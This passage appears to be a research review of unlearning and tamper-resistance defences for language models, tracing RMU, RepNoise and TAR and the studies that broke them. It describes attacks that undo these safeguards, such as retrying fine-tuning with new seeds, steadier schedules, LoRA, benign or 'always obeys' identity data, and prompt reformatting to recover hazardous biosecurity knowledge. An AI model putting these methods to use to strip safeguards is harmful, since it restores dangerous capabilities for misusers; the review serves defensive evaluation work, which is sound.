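For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that reduced accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. A model that only guessed would have a recovery rate of at least 25%. The attack also recovered most of the accuracy lost by the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released, so the result did not depend on how Deeb and Roger had applied RMU.

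Deeb and Roger tested whether these methods failed because they also had to protect the model's other abilities. They made RMU stronger on the question set about years until accuracy on the retained material had fallen to 25%. Retraining still brought accuracy on the unlearned dates back to a high level, which suggests that the dates had remained in the model.

For the made-up birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers were below 35%, not far above chance. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so a developer can easily reverse the changes. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which first teach a model invented facts and then make it forget them, may make unlearning look more reliable than it is for hazardous knowledge, which normally comes from pretraining. Deeb and Roger tested only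 one set of fine-tuned facts and left the question to later work.

That result corrected an earlier version of the paper, in which the attack seemed to recover the unlearned facts. The birthday set in that version contained a few duplicate names with different birth years. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared. The test therefore depends heavily on the facts being independent of one another, and the corrected result shows that an unlearning method can pass it.

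A model that hides each fact separately might also pass, so Deeb and Roger tested the attack on a model they knew was hiding facts. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it was 98% accurate, then ran unlearning on only the second half, which left the facts in the first half. The unlearning also had to preserve other birthdays of the same kind, which pushed the model to hide particular people's birthdays instead of birthdays in general. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays it was meant to forget and stayed at 82% on those it was meant to keep. Retraining quickly raised the 35% to 83%. The attack can therefore find knowledge hidden person by person, at least in this artificial case.

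Some kinds of dangerous knowledge are hard to divide into independent facts. Deeb and Roger give the example of programming, where practice on one problem helps with the next. The test is therefore better at measuring whether a model still knows particular facts than whether it could guide someone through a long task.

### Prompts, and an attack that failed

*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, June 2025) tested eight unlearning methods on the WMDP biosecurity questions using prompts alone. The prompts rephrased the questions, translated them, or put irrelevant text in front of them. One method, ELM, had reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 66.5% to about 30%, and one kind of irrelevant text brought it back to 57.3%. Models treated with RMU and two other methods changed little under any of the prompts and kept their general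 abilities. Models treated with the remaining four methods also resisted, but they had lost general ability, which may explain part of their resistance.

Jang and colleagues describe RMU's result as robust removal, but the 2024 experiments contradict this. Fine-tuning an RMU-treated model on ten passages of general biology brought the hazardous knowledge back, and so did changing its activations without any training. A model's resistance to prompts is therefore not evidence that it has lost the facts.

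Their work also corrected some earlier claims that overstated how much knowledge could be recovered. Only about 40% of the RMU model's replies named one of the four options, and about 40% of those were right. Counting every malformed reply as wrong gives a very low score, so any prompt that fixes the format will seem to recover knowledge. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* had reported that simple prompts raised accuracy by up to 1,750%, which is possible only from a starting score of about 5% or less, far below the 25% that guessing earns on a four-option test. Jang and colleagues think that formatting accounts for many of the reported successes. This criticism doesn't apply to the results of Łucki and colleagues, who counted the option to which the model gave the highest probability, whatever it went on to write.

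Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reported an exception in *Beyond forgetting*, a study of RMU variants. They returned to an idea in CUT, RMU's predecessor, and pushed the activations for hazardous text in a meaningful direction, such as one associated with truthfulness or refusal. For comparison, they made a version with a random direction, which lowered Zephyr-7B's biosecurity accuracy from 63.9% to 26.8%. They then repeated the attacks of Łucki and colleagues with between 5 and 1,000 training examples. A small number of examples from the forget set or the general biology papers restored the knowledge, but Wikipedia text did not.

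Much of this apparent conflict with the finding that unrelated data undoes unlearning comes from how the studies label their data. Biology text undoes unlearning in both, but Dang and colleagues class the general biology papers as relevant to the forget set, while Łucki and colleagues called the same papers unrelated.

Another result from Dang and colleagues is harder to explain by the relevance of the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned the random-direction model on five examples from the cybersecurity forget set and tested it on biosecurity. Accuracy rose from 26.8% to 58.1%, recovering 84% of the accuracy lost to unlearning. Text about computer security contains no virology, so the model must already have had that knowledge.

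Fine-tuning on five passages about hacking restored the model's knowledge of viruses, while fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not. The likeliest explanation is how Dang and colleagues made the model. They unlearned both hazardous subjects in a single run, so text about either one disturbs the model's activations in the same way, and fine-tuning on that text teaches the model to stop producing the disturbance. Wikipedia text was the retain set, and the unlearning run kept the model's activations on it unchanged. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia therefore never triggers the disturbance and doesn't teach the model to remove it.

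If that is right, a useful test needs data that triggers the suppression without containing the answers. Failure to recover knowledge by fine-tuning on Wikipedia text is weak evidence of removal, and a developer who tried only that would pass a model that still had the knowledge. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, found the same pattern more widely. Methods that redirect activations, like RMU, were more resistant to fine-tuning on other subjects, while methods related to gradient ascent were generally more resistant to retraining on the forgotten subject. The weaker recovery of NPO after five forget-set examples also fits this pattern.

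Some of Dang and colleagues' variants were harder to attack through fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on five biosecurity examples from the forget set did not raise the score of the version that pushed activations towards truthfulness, which was 29.7% before the attack and 25.3% after it. But the same model scored 62.8% when they cancelled the shift in its activations. They acknowledge that their methods may amount to "superficial masking" and do not claim to have erased anything.

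## Mid-2024: training models in advance to resist fine-tuning

Li and colleagues had designed RMU mainly for companies that keep their models' weights private. Two defences from mid-2024, RepNoise and TAR, were designed for cases where the attacker already has the weights and the developer can no longer intervene. Both change the model before release so that later fine-tuning works poorly. Their inventors measured success by how much fine-tuning a model could withstand, but described it in stronger terms.

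### Turning harmful text into noise

Representation noising, or RepNoise, came first, in May 2024. In *Representation noising can prevent harmful fine-tuning on LLMs*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) wanted to stop attackers from fine-tuning a chat model to answer harmful questions or write abusive text, so they tested the model's behaviour rather than its knowledge of subjects such as virology. In their view, ordinary safety training only routes around a model's harmful abilities, so fine-tuning easily brings them back. They wrote that RepNoise instead works by "removing information about harmful representations", where a representation is the activations that the model computes from a text.

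The method uses pairs of answers to the same harmful question, one that complies and one that refuses. Training minimises

loss = stability loss + α · noise loss − β · harmful-text loss

The stability loss is the model's ordinary prediction error on the safe answers, and keeping it low keeps the model useful. The harmful-text loss is the same error on the compliant answers, but the minus sign makes training raise it, as in gradient ascent. The noise loss measures how far the activations for the compliant answers are from random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and training reduces that distance at every layer. The constants α and β set the relative weights of the three losses.

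Rosati and colleagues added the noise loss because gradient ascent mostly changes the last layers. The model stops writing harmful text, but its earlier layers still carry the information needed to write it, so an attacker has to change little to restore the behaviour. If the activations were pure noise, they would carry no information about the text, and no later layer could use them. One experiment supported this focus on earlier layers. When the researchers kept the first ten layers fixed while applying RepNoise, the defence failed completely, but when they fixed layers 20 to 31 instead, it worked almost as well as with no layers fixed.

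They gave a precise definition of "removing information": reducing the mutual information between the activations for harmful text and the harmful output, ideally to zero. Deeb and Roger's definition is about the weights instead. A model's activations can be useless for a task before an attack and useful again after a little training, as had happened with RMU.

Rosati and colleagues therefore needed to argue that uninformative activations also make a model slow to retrain. They adapted a formula for the probability that training moves a model from one set of weights to another. This probability depends on the difference in prediction error between the two and on how difficult the path between them is. From a simplified version of the formula, they derived that the weights whose activations carry the least information about harmful text are also the hardest to train towards harm. The simplification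 left out the randomness of training and set another term to zero, though they acknowledged that this term might play a major role.

Their test of success came from *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024), which assumes that an attacker can run only a limited number of training steps. A defended model should need more steps than that to become harmful. It should also keep its general abilities, withstand attacks that use examples the defender has not seen, and still learn harmless tasks. None of these criteria concerns information. By this standard, the claim for RepNoise is about how much training an attack needs, and the removal of information is a theory of why that amount rises.

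### How far RepNoise held

The main experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions and answers, at three levels of intensity. A classifier scored its replies from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The original model scored 0.05 before the attacks and between 0.47 and 0.74 after them, while the model defended with RepNoise never scored above 0.13. Additional safety training gave no protection, and gradient ascent helped only against the weaker attacks. RepNoise lowered MMLU accuracy from 46% to 45%, and the defended model learned harmless tasks, such as turning structured data into sentences, as well as the original did.

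These scores come from a case that favours the defender, because the defence was trained on the same examples that the attacker later used. RepNoise still worked when Rosati and colleagues held back five of their dataset's fourteen categories of harm from the defence's training, including violence and crime, and then attacked with those. But fine-tuning on harmful questions from a different dataset could break the defence. Protection against harmful questions also didn't carry over to toxic text, and attackers who used more data or more intense training could still succeed.

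The classifier's score is also imprecise. A model with random weights, which cannot write a sentence, scored at least 0.46 after the same fine-tuning because it had begun to imitate the training data. Two attacks in a wider series left the RepNoise model unable to write fluently but turned the original into a fluent, harmful model. A broken model is useless to an attacker, so this counts as resistance, but a low score may reflect damage to the model more than any loss of harmful knowledge.

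As evidence of removal, Rosati and colleagues trained linear probes to tell from a model's activations whether a text was harmful. The probes were less accurate on the RepNoise model than on the original, and harmful fine-tuning did not restore their accuracy. As with RMU, such probes can miss what a model still knows. They also don't measure whether the model can write a harmful answer.

### A change of title

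Rosati and colleagues first released the paper on 23 May 2024 and wrote in its heading that representation noising "can prevent" harmful fine-tuning. When Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that August, they cited the paper under a stronger title, "Representation noising effectively prevents harmful fine-tuning on LLMs". Rosati and colleagues revised their paper on 7, 28 and 30 October. The last version is titled *Representation Noising: A Defence Mechanism Against Harmful Finetuning*, which doesn't mention prevention, and they presented it under that title at NeurIPS on 12 December.

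They also changed the abstract. In May they had called RepNoise "effective even when attackers have access to the weights", and in the last version they wrote that it "operates" in that situation. They added a closing sentence acknowledging areas where it "still remains ineffective", but kept the sentence about removing information.

In their conference slides, Rosati and colleagues put the warning "RepNoise Can be Broken!" beside the main results and listed as one limitation that attackers could train a model from scratch. The claim that RepNoise removes information has outlasted the paper's first title. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still describes the goal of RepNoise as "eliminating actionable information" from the model's representations.

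### Rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa and Bharathi had worked on the WMDP paper, and their own defence, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), also dealt with hazardous knowledge. It is designed for an attacker who can change the weights freely but can fine-tune for only a limited number of steps, for example 1,000 to 5,000. Tamirisa and colleagues left out attackers with a significant fraction of the computing used in pretraining, because such attackers could train their own model without safeguards.

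The first of TAR's two phases applies an ordinary unlearning method, which does not have to resist tampering. Tamirisa and colleagues used Random Mapping, a method related to RMU that pushes the activations for each word or word fragment of hazardous text towards its own fixed random vector. Used alone, Random Mapping cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on the WMDP biosecurity questions from 70.5% to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raised the score to an average of 59.4%.

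The second phase tries to make the low score last. It searches for weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) means the model's weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them, and the average covers several kinds of simulated attack. The tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, is low if the model still does badly on hazardous text after the attack. The retain loss, L_retain, applies to the model before the attack. It adds the prediction error on harmless text to the squared distance between the model's activations on that text and those of a reference copy. Minimizing it keeps the model's other abilities close to what they were. The two λ constants set the weight of each loss.

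Henderson and colleagues had used the same basic design in MLAC. TAR starts from a model that has already been through unlearning and uses a different loss to oppose the attacker.

One round of the second phase goes as follows:

1. The training program sets aside a batch of hazardous text that the simulated attacker will not see.
2. Starting from the current weights, it plays the attacker and fine-tunes the model for 64 steps. For biosecurity, the attacker's data is hazardous biology text, sometimes after a spell of harmless text.
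3. At intervals during the attack, it measures L_TR on the batch it set aside and calculates which change to the weights would lower it.
4. It averages these changes, goes back to the weights from before the attack, and calculates which change would lower the retain loss there.
5. It combines the two changes, makes one small update to the pre-attack weights, and begins the next round.

For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds.

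TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. It calculates the change that would help at the attacked weights and applies it to the starting weights. An exact calculation would trace how a change in the starting weights affects every later step of the attack, which would take too much computation with billions of weights.

Suppose a model has only one weight, 2.0, and the attack moves it to 1.5. At 1.5, the slope of L_TR is −0.4, so a larger weight would make the model more resistant. At 2.0, the slope of the retain loss is 0.6, so a larger weight would harm general ability. If λ_TR is 4 and λ_retain is 1, the combined slope is 4 × (−0.4) + 0.6 = −1.0. With a step size of 0.1, the program raises the weight from 2.0 to 2.1, and the next simulated attack starts from there.

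### Why entropy worked better

The choice of tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, made a large difference. An attacker's fine-tuning lowers the model's cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives the correct next word a low probability. The obvious defence, which Henderson and colleagues had used, is to train the model so that its cross-entropy is high after the attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues found that training a model to maximise an attacker's cross-entropy loss can run out of control, because that loss has no upper limit. Even when they capped it, the model learned to make the loss jump in the first few steps of the attack, and the attacker then recovered quickly.

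They had more success by maximising entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all next words, regardless of which is correct. With a vocabulary of four words, one model might give the correct word a probability of 0.1% and a single wrong word 99.7%. Its cross-entropy is 6.9, but its entropy is close to zero because it is confident in one word. A second model that gives each word 25% has a cross-entropy and an entropy of about 1.4. Maximising entropy therefore favours the second model, which has no preference, whereas maximising cross-entropy favours the first, which is confidently wrong.

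Tamirisa and colleagues reasoned that high entropy would hinder the attacker throughout the attack, because a model must favour the correct word to have low cross-entropy, and it cannot do that while spreading its probability evenly. In their comparison, training for high entropy eventually kept the attacker's loss high at all 64 steps. This result comes from experiments in one setting, and they did not prove that the loss must stay high against other attacks.

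The resistance also lasted well beyond 64 steps. In a biosecurity attack of 1,000 steps, the attacker's loss stopped falling after about 200 steps and never went below 7. Against a model treated with LLMU, an older unlearning method, the same attack took fewer than 20 steps to reach the loss range where hazardous knowledge usually returns. Longer simulated attacks during training tended to make the model resist for longer, but they also required more compute.

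### The first claims for TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues wrote in the abstract of the August version that attackers "cannot remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". They tested TAR with 28 attacks on biosecurity knowledge and 24 each on chemical security and cybersecurity. Most ran for 1,000 steps, and two of the biosecurity attacks ran for 5,000. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. General ability is accuracy on MMLU, excluding the subjects closest to the one being unlearned.

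| Subject | Defence | General ability | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Biosecurity | RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 57.7 |
| Biosecurity | TAR | 54.9 | 24.0 | 31.3 |
| Chemical security | None | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| Chemical security | RMU | 67.6 | 27.5 | 44.6 |
| Chemical security | TAR | 57.9 | 29.2 | 27.6 |
| Cybersecurity | None | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
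| Cybersecurity | RMU | 66.8 | 29.5 | 39.9 |
| Cybersecurity | TAR | 55.8 | 26.3 | 29.5 |

On average, the biosecurity attacks recovered about 16% of the accuracy that TAR had removed, compared with 67% for RMU. No method tested before had resisted attacks nearly as well on a model of that size while leaving it usable. Tamirisa and colleagues adapted MLAC to the same model for comparison, and the attacks raised the MLAC-trained model's biosecurity accuracy from 31.2% to 59.6%.

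An average across attacks can mislead because a real attacker can choose the attack that works best. TAR failed against both biosecurity attacks that used LoRA, though it resisted 23 of the 24 chemical security attacks and 21 of the 24 cybersecurity attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues reported the LoRA failure in the main text and expected that later work could easily fix it. A re-evaluation in December 2024 found other attacks that worked.

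The 28 biosecurity attacks were also less varied than their number suggests. Twenty used text from one collection and differed only in how they trained on it. That collection had also supplied data for the simulated attackers. Four others, including the two 5,000-step attacks, used hazardous biology text that was not part of TAR's training, so they are better evidence that the defence generalises.

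Tamirisa and colleagues also found attacks that broke early versions of TAR, and they improved the defence. One attack, which combined harmless and hazardous text in sequence, raised biosecurity accuracy to 63.9%. After they added a short version of it to the simulated attacks used in training, the full attack reached only 24.7%, and the average across all 28 attacks fell from 50.2% to 31.3%. This showed that a developer can repair a known weakness. But part of the final result measures resistance to an attack that TAR had already been trained against in a shorter form, so it is weaker evidence of resistance to attacks nobody had thought of.

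TAR considerably reduced general ability. The biosecurity version scored 54.9% on the remaining MMLU subjects, down from 67.3%, a loss of 29% of the original model's margin above guessing. RMU had lowered the score by 1.5 points. Tamirisa and colleagues called TAR's reduction a "modest trade-off". Cutting the weight on the tamper-resistance loss to a quarter raised general ability to 62.5%, but average accuracy after the attacks then rose to 40.8%.

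The model could still learn new harmless material. After fine-tuning on economics texts, the biosecurity version's score on economics questions rose from 56.7% to 64.2%, while its WMDP score stayed at 24.0%. Public weights are valuable partly because people can adapt them, so a defence that blocked all further training would remove much of the reason to release them.

TAR did much less to protect refusals. After five attacks that fine-tuned the models on harmful conversations, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on the TAR version and 72.5% on the ordinary model. Before any fine-tuning, the TAR version was easier to jailbreak, at 31.4% against 14.7% for the ordinary model, and its conversation score was lower, at 6.3 out of 10 against 8.1. A RepNoise model reached 74.5% in the same test after fine-tuning, no better than the ordinary model, although it was built on the older Llama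 2.

The first version of the TAR paper also described the method much more cautiously in an appendix on limitations. There, Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that tamper resistance "raises the initial costs for adversaries" but that attackers can eventually get around it. They recommended it as a supplement to other protections.

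## December 2024 to February 2025: the re-evaluation, and the rewritten TAR paper

Until late 2024, most of the evidence that TAR and RepNoise could withstand fine-tuning came from the researchers who invented them. That December, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) at Princeton University and Google tested both defences again in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They mostly repeated the inventors' own attacks with small changes, and both defences failed.

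The group shared the inventors' goal. One member, Peter Henderson, had led the work on self-destructing models, and he, Boyi Wei and Yangsibo Huang had worked on Łucki and colleagues' attacks on unlearned models. The group chose TAR and RepNoise because the inventors had stated clearly which attacker they assumed and what would count as failure. Its attacks used only fine-tuning, the one kind of tampering either team claimed to resist, and it checked its reconstructions with both teams. It tested only the biosecurity version of TAR because Tamirisa and colleagues had not released the weights of the other two.

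### The same attacks, run five times

Fine-tuning programs normally shuffle the training texts, and a number called the random seed determines the order. Two attacks that differ only in their seeds can therefore produce different weights.

The code that Rosati and colleagues had used to attack RepNoise did not shuffle the texts, so each attack gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues reproduced the reported scores with that code, then ran each attack five times with shuffling as the only change. The reported scores fell within the range of the new ones, but at two of the three attack intensities, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost as high as the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat.

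The results for TAR were similar. Qi and colleagues reran three of the original attacks five times each, fine-tuning the model for 1,000 steps on text from the forget set. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions to about 45%. Those figures again fell within the range of the new runs, but the most successful run of each attack raised accuracy above 60%, close to the 70.5% that the model scores without any defence.

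The original TAR code was supposed to shuffle the texts, but Qi and colleagues noticed that a software tool could override the researcher's seed and remove the randomness. Tamirisa and colleagues later confirmed that the tool had replaced their seeds with a default, so their test attacks used only text orderings that had already appeared in TAR's training.

An attacker can get past a defence that fails only sometimes by trying again and keeping the best result. Suppose an attack succeeds in one run out of five. Five attempts give a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of at least one success, and ten give 89%. The attacker needs five attempts on average, so the defence makes the attack five times as expensive. But if one attempt costs tens of dollars, as Casper and colleagues estimate for attacks of thousands of steps, that increase will stop very few people.

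### Another training program, another schedule

The RepNoise and TAR teams had each written their own fine-tuning programs. Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with a widely used program from the company Hugging Face, keeping the same model, data and settings. Attacks on RepNoise became more consistent and left the defended model as harmful as the undefended one. Attacks on TAR also became more consistent and more successful.

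For RepNoise, a bug in the original code may explain part of the difference. Training programs pad short texts with filler so that all the texts in a batch have the same length, and they should ignore the filler when they calculate the prediction error. The original code counted it, so part of the attacker's training went into predicting filler. This weakened the attack and made the defence look stronger.

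Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of the questions in the RepNoise test set appeared in the data that Rosati and colleagues had used to train the defence and to attack it. This overlap could have favoured either the defence or the attack. Qi and colleagues used the same data in their main experiments to keep their results comparable with the original ones.

Qi and colleagues then looked at how TAR stopped some attacks. In the first few steps of these attacks, the calculated changes to the weights were extremely large, and the model's prediction error jumped. They suspect that the attacks failed because these oversized updates damaged the model. If so, an attacker who avoids the early instability should succeed.

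They tested this with a new attack that used the same text and 1,000 steps but a steadier training schedule. The jump largely disappeared, the prediction error fell smoothly towards zero, and the attack consistently restored most of the lost accuracy. The original attack that differed only in its schedule had given very uneven results and sometimes failed.

Tamirisa and colleagues had rejected an older training objective partly because it produced an early jump in the attacker's loss that the attacker could get past. Their own objective seems to have had much the same weakness against a steadier attacker.

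Qi and colleagues also confirmed that fine-tuning with LoRA largely breaks TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues had reported themselves.

### Recovery from harmless data

These attacks on TAR used hazardous text, so they did not show whether the model had retained the knowledge or relearned it. To find out, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model for 1,000 steps on the retain set alone, using the steadier schedule. Accuracy on the biosecurity questions largely recovered, both with the original code and with their own. They concluded that the knowledge had probably stayed in the model.

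The evidence is good but less clear-cut than it was for RMU, which ten passages of general biology had been enough to undo, because TAR's retain set was related to the hazardous subject. Tamirisa and colleagues had selected biology-related text from a large public collection and used a language model to sort it, which put 7,558 samples in the forget set and 42,426 in the retain set. An attack of 1,000 steps can go through all 42,426, and some could contain facts that help with the questions. But TAR's own training had drawn on the same samples to preserve general ability, so further training on them is unlikely to have taught the model most of an expert subject.

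Qi and colleagues attacked RepNoise with only 100 examples, none of which contained a harmful question. One set of examples gave the model a new identity as an assistant that always obeys. The other consisted of ordinary questions and answers, selected by a method for finding harmless data that weakens safety training. Either set largely restored the model's willingness to answer harmful questions. The attacks used more computing than Rosati and colleagues' attacks with 1,000 harmful examples and less than those with 10,000, so they did not make up for the small number of examples with much more computing.

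Neither set was a random sample of harmless data, so the result doesn't show that any 100 examples would work. But the model couldn't have learned how to carry out the harmful tasks in the test from either set, so it must have kept most of what it needed to answer. This is strong evidence against Rosati and colleagues' claim that RepNoise removes harmful information.

### The corrected model of October 2024

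One weakness showed up without any fine-tuning. The first public version of TAR's biosecurity model scored about 25% on the standard WMDP test, which uses bare questions. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's usual chat format, the model tended to reply in free text, so they had GPT-4o or human readers identify the option chosen in each reply. Accuracy was above 45% by either method.

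An attacker could therefore recover much of the knowledge by changing the format of a question. Jang and colleagues later attributed many apparent recoveries to repaired formatting, but that does not explain this one, because the lower score came from the standard test, which always yields one of the four letters, and a model without the knowledge should score about 25% however it replies.

After Qi and colleagues finished testing this model, the inventors independently released a corrected one, dated 14 October 2024 in their code repository. They had found that one of the datasets meant to preserve ordinary abilities contained a large amount of the biology that TAR was supposed to remove, so they cleaned the data and retrained the model with the same method. When Qi and colleagues tested the new model, the change of format no longer raised its accuracy. At the inventors' request, Qi and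 colleagues used the corrected model for their main results, so the successful fine-tuning attacks on TAR described above were against that version.

The correction further reduced the fluency of the model's answers to ordinary biology questions. Qi and colleagues wrote 100 of these questions, including "What is microbiology?", and measured the fluency of the answers with perplexity, which rises as a text becomes harder for a language model to predict. The answers averaged 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the corrected one. Perplexity does not measure accuracy, but many of the corrected model's answers were nonsense.

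This also suggests why training on the retain set worked so well as an attack. Ordinary biology text may trigger the same disturbance in the model as hazardous biology text, so training on the ordinary text removes the disturbance for both. Similarly, in Dang and colleagues' experiment, training on text about hacking restored knowledge of viruses.

### What TAR did to the rest of the model

Tamirisa and colleagues had measured general ability mainly with MMLU, a multiple-choice test that requires only a letter as an answer. Qi and colleagues added tests that require written answers, and most of those scores fell sharply. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in per cent. The last two tests measure how often the model complies with harmful requests, so lower scores are better.

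| Test | No defence | First TAR model | Corrected TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions, multiple choice) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 20.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| TruthfulQA (truthful, informative answers) | 44.2 | 27.6 | 31.6 |
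| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| HEx-PHI (harmful requests) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

The corrected model scored 4.8% on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren, compared with 74.4% for the original model, because its replies were often nonsense. It did better than the first TAR model on reasoning and programming but still scored less than half as high as the original model on each. Qi and colleagues knew that TAR models are sensitive to prompt format, so they tried two formats and reported the one more favourable to TAR. The losses are therefore unlikely to come from the choice of format.

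MMLU scores did not reflect most of this damage. TAR's score fell by only about 10 points. MMLU is multiple choice, so a model that can no longer write a coherent paragraph may still give the right letter the highest probability.

TAR also made the model more willing to answer harmful requests on other subjects. Qi and colleagues suggest that the extra training may have made the model forget some of its refusal training, as ordinary fine-tuning does. A developer who used TAR to protect against biological weapons would therefore have weakened the model's safeguards against other misuse.

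### How an average hid the attacks that worked

Qi and colleagues objected that TAR's average over 28 biosecurity attacks depended on which attacks the list contained. Twenty were variants of a single attack, and the two LoRA attacks that broke TAR had only about 7% of the weight in the average.

Suppose 26 attacks leave a model at 28% accuracy and two raise it to 65%. The average is (26 × 28 + 2 × 65) ÷ 28 = 30.6%, which looks like near-total resistance, although either of the two successful attacks recovers most of the knowledge. Adding ten more attacks that leave accuracy at 28% would lower the average to 29.9% without making the model any safer.

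Qi and colleagues therefore wanted defenders to emphasise the worst result and limit their claims to the attacks they had tested thoroughly. They wrote that methods like TAR and RepNoise may still raise attackers' costs in some cases, and that later versions might do better. They had tested whether the two defences protect against a determined attacker, and left open how much the defences would hinder a careless one.

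### What changed in the TAR paper

Tamirisa and colleagues revised the TAR paper in February 2025 and published it at ICLR 2025, the machine-learning conference where Qi and colleagues also published their re-evaluation. The table compares the revised text with the September 2024 text. All accuracy figures are for the biosecurity version of the model.

| Point | September 2024 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
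| Fine-tuning that TAR withstands, according to the abstract | "thousands" of steps | "hundreds" of steps |
| Example of the attacker's budget | 1,000 to 5,000 steps | 500 steps |
| Biosecurity attacks tested | 28 | 26 |
| Longest of those attacks | 5,000 steps | 500 steps |
| Jailbreak prompts | no exclusion stated | outside the threat model |
| Loss of general ability | a "modest trade-off" | 10.6% on average |
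| WMDP accuracy before attack | 24.0% | 28.1% |
| Average WMDP accuracy after attack | 31.3% | 35.2% |

The largest change is to the number of attack steps, which the new claim limits to roughly 500. In an appendix, Tamirisa and colleagues report repeating a 1,000-step attack with five different orders of the training text. The attacker's error stayed high for about 500 steps in every run, but after that the results varied between runs. They therefore reran the tests with 500-step attacks, repeating each one three times with different seeds.

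The new list omits the two 5,000-step attacks, which used hazardous biology text from outside TAR's training. Only two attacks using that text remain, both 500 steps long. The other attacks, most of which had run for 1,000 steps, now also stop at 500.

TAR's accuracy after the attacks rose from 31.3% to 35.2%, but this does not by itself mean that the new model resists less well. Tamirisa and colleagues had retrained it on the cleaned data, and it started from 28.1% instead of 24.0%. Attackers regained about 16% of the lost accuracy in the 2024 results and 17% in the 2025 results. The 2025 attacks used half the steps or fewer, but they were not simply easier, since RMU's average accuracy after attack rose from 57.7% to 64.9% and its recovered share from 67% to 86%. TAR kept a large advantage over RMU in this comparison.

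The rewritten paper also narrowed the claim by excluding jailbreaks. Tamirisa and colleagues now considered only attackers who fine-tune the model, and suggested defending against harmful prompts as future work. The new claim would not cover the change of question format that had exposed the first TAR model's weakness. They had fixed that weakness by then, but the claim also excludes any other prompt that might bring the knowledge out.

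### TAR's final numbers

The 10.6% loss is the average drop on MMLU, in percentage points, across the three versions of the model. This was slightly smaller than the 2024 average of 11.7 points, calculated from the reported scores, and the 2025 text was the first to state an average in the main discussion. The figure still comes from MMLU alone, so it doesn't reflect the collapse that Qi and colleagues found when the model had to write out its answers.

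The ICLR paper also gives the score after each attack, so readers can see the worst case behind each average. The table shows the final results for all three subjects as percentages. General ability is again accuracy on MMLU, excluding the closest subjects.

| Subject | General ability, no defence → TAR | WMDP, no defence | WMDP, TAR before attack | TAR after attack, average | TAR after the most successful attack |
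|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 67.3 → 54.7 | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 68 |
| Chemical security | 68.2 → 56.5 | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 38 |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2 → 60.7 | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 36 |

In biosecurity, 18 of the 26 attacks left accuracy at 30% or below, two raised it to 43% and 44%, and six raised it above 50%. The most successful, a LoRA attack, reached 68%, recovering about 94% of the lost accuracy. It used text from the same collection as TAR's simulated attackers and needed only 500 steps. The other LoRA attack reached 62%. The remaining four used training schedules unlike those simulated during TAR's training and reached between 52% and 61%.

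TAR did better in the other two subjects, where the most successful attack recovered about half of the lost accuracy. These figures may understate the worst case, because each is an average over three runs and an attacker would keep the best one. Qi and colleagues could not test the models for these subjects, so the results have had less scrutiny than those for biosecurity.

Two of the 26 biosecurity attacks used only the retain set, and both left accuracy at 24%. Qi and colleagues had largely restored the knowledge with the same text, but they used twice as many steps and a steadier schedule. None of the 26 attacks uses that schedule, so the 2025 results do not show whether TAR can withstand even 500 steps of the attack designed to exploit its known weakness.

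### What stayed the same

The rewrite left some broad claims in place. In the 2025 abstract, Tamirisa and colleagues still wrote that adversaries "cannot remove the safeguards even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning", but in their own biosecurity tests, six attacks of 500 steps removed most or nearly all of the protection. They also still described TAR as preserving benign abilities, and wrote that accuracy after attack was near chance "for nearly all attacks", which was true of 18 of the 26 biosecurity attacks.

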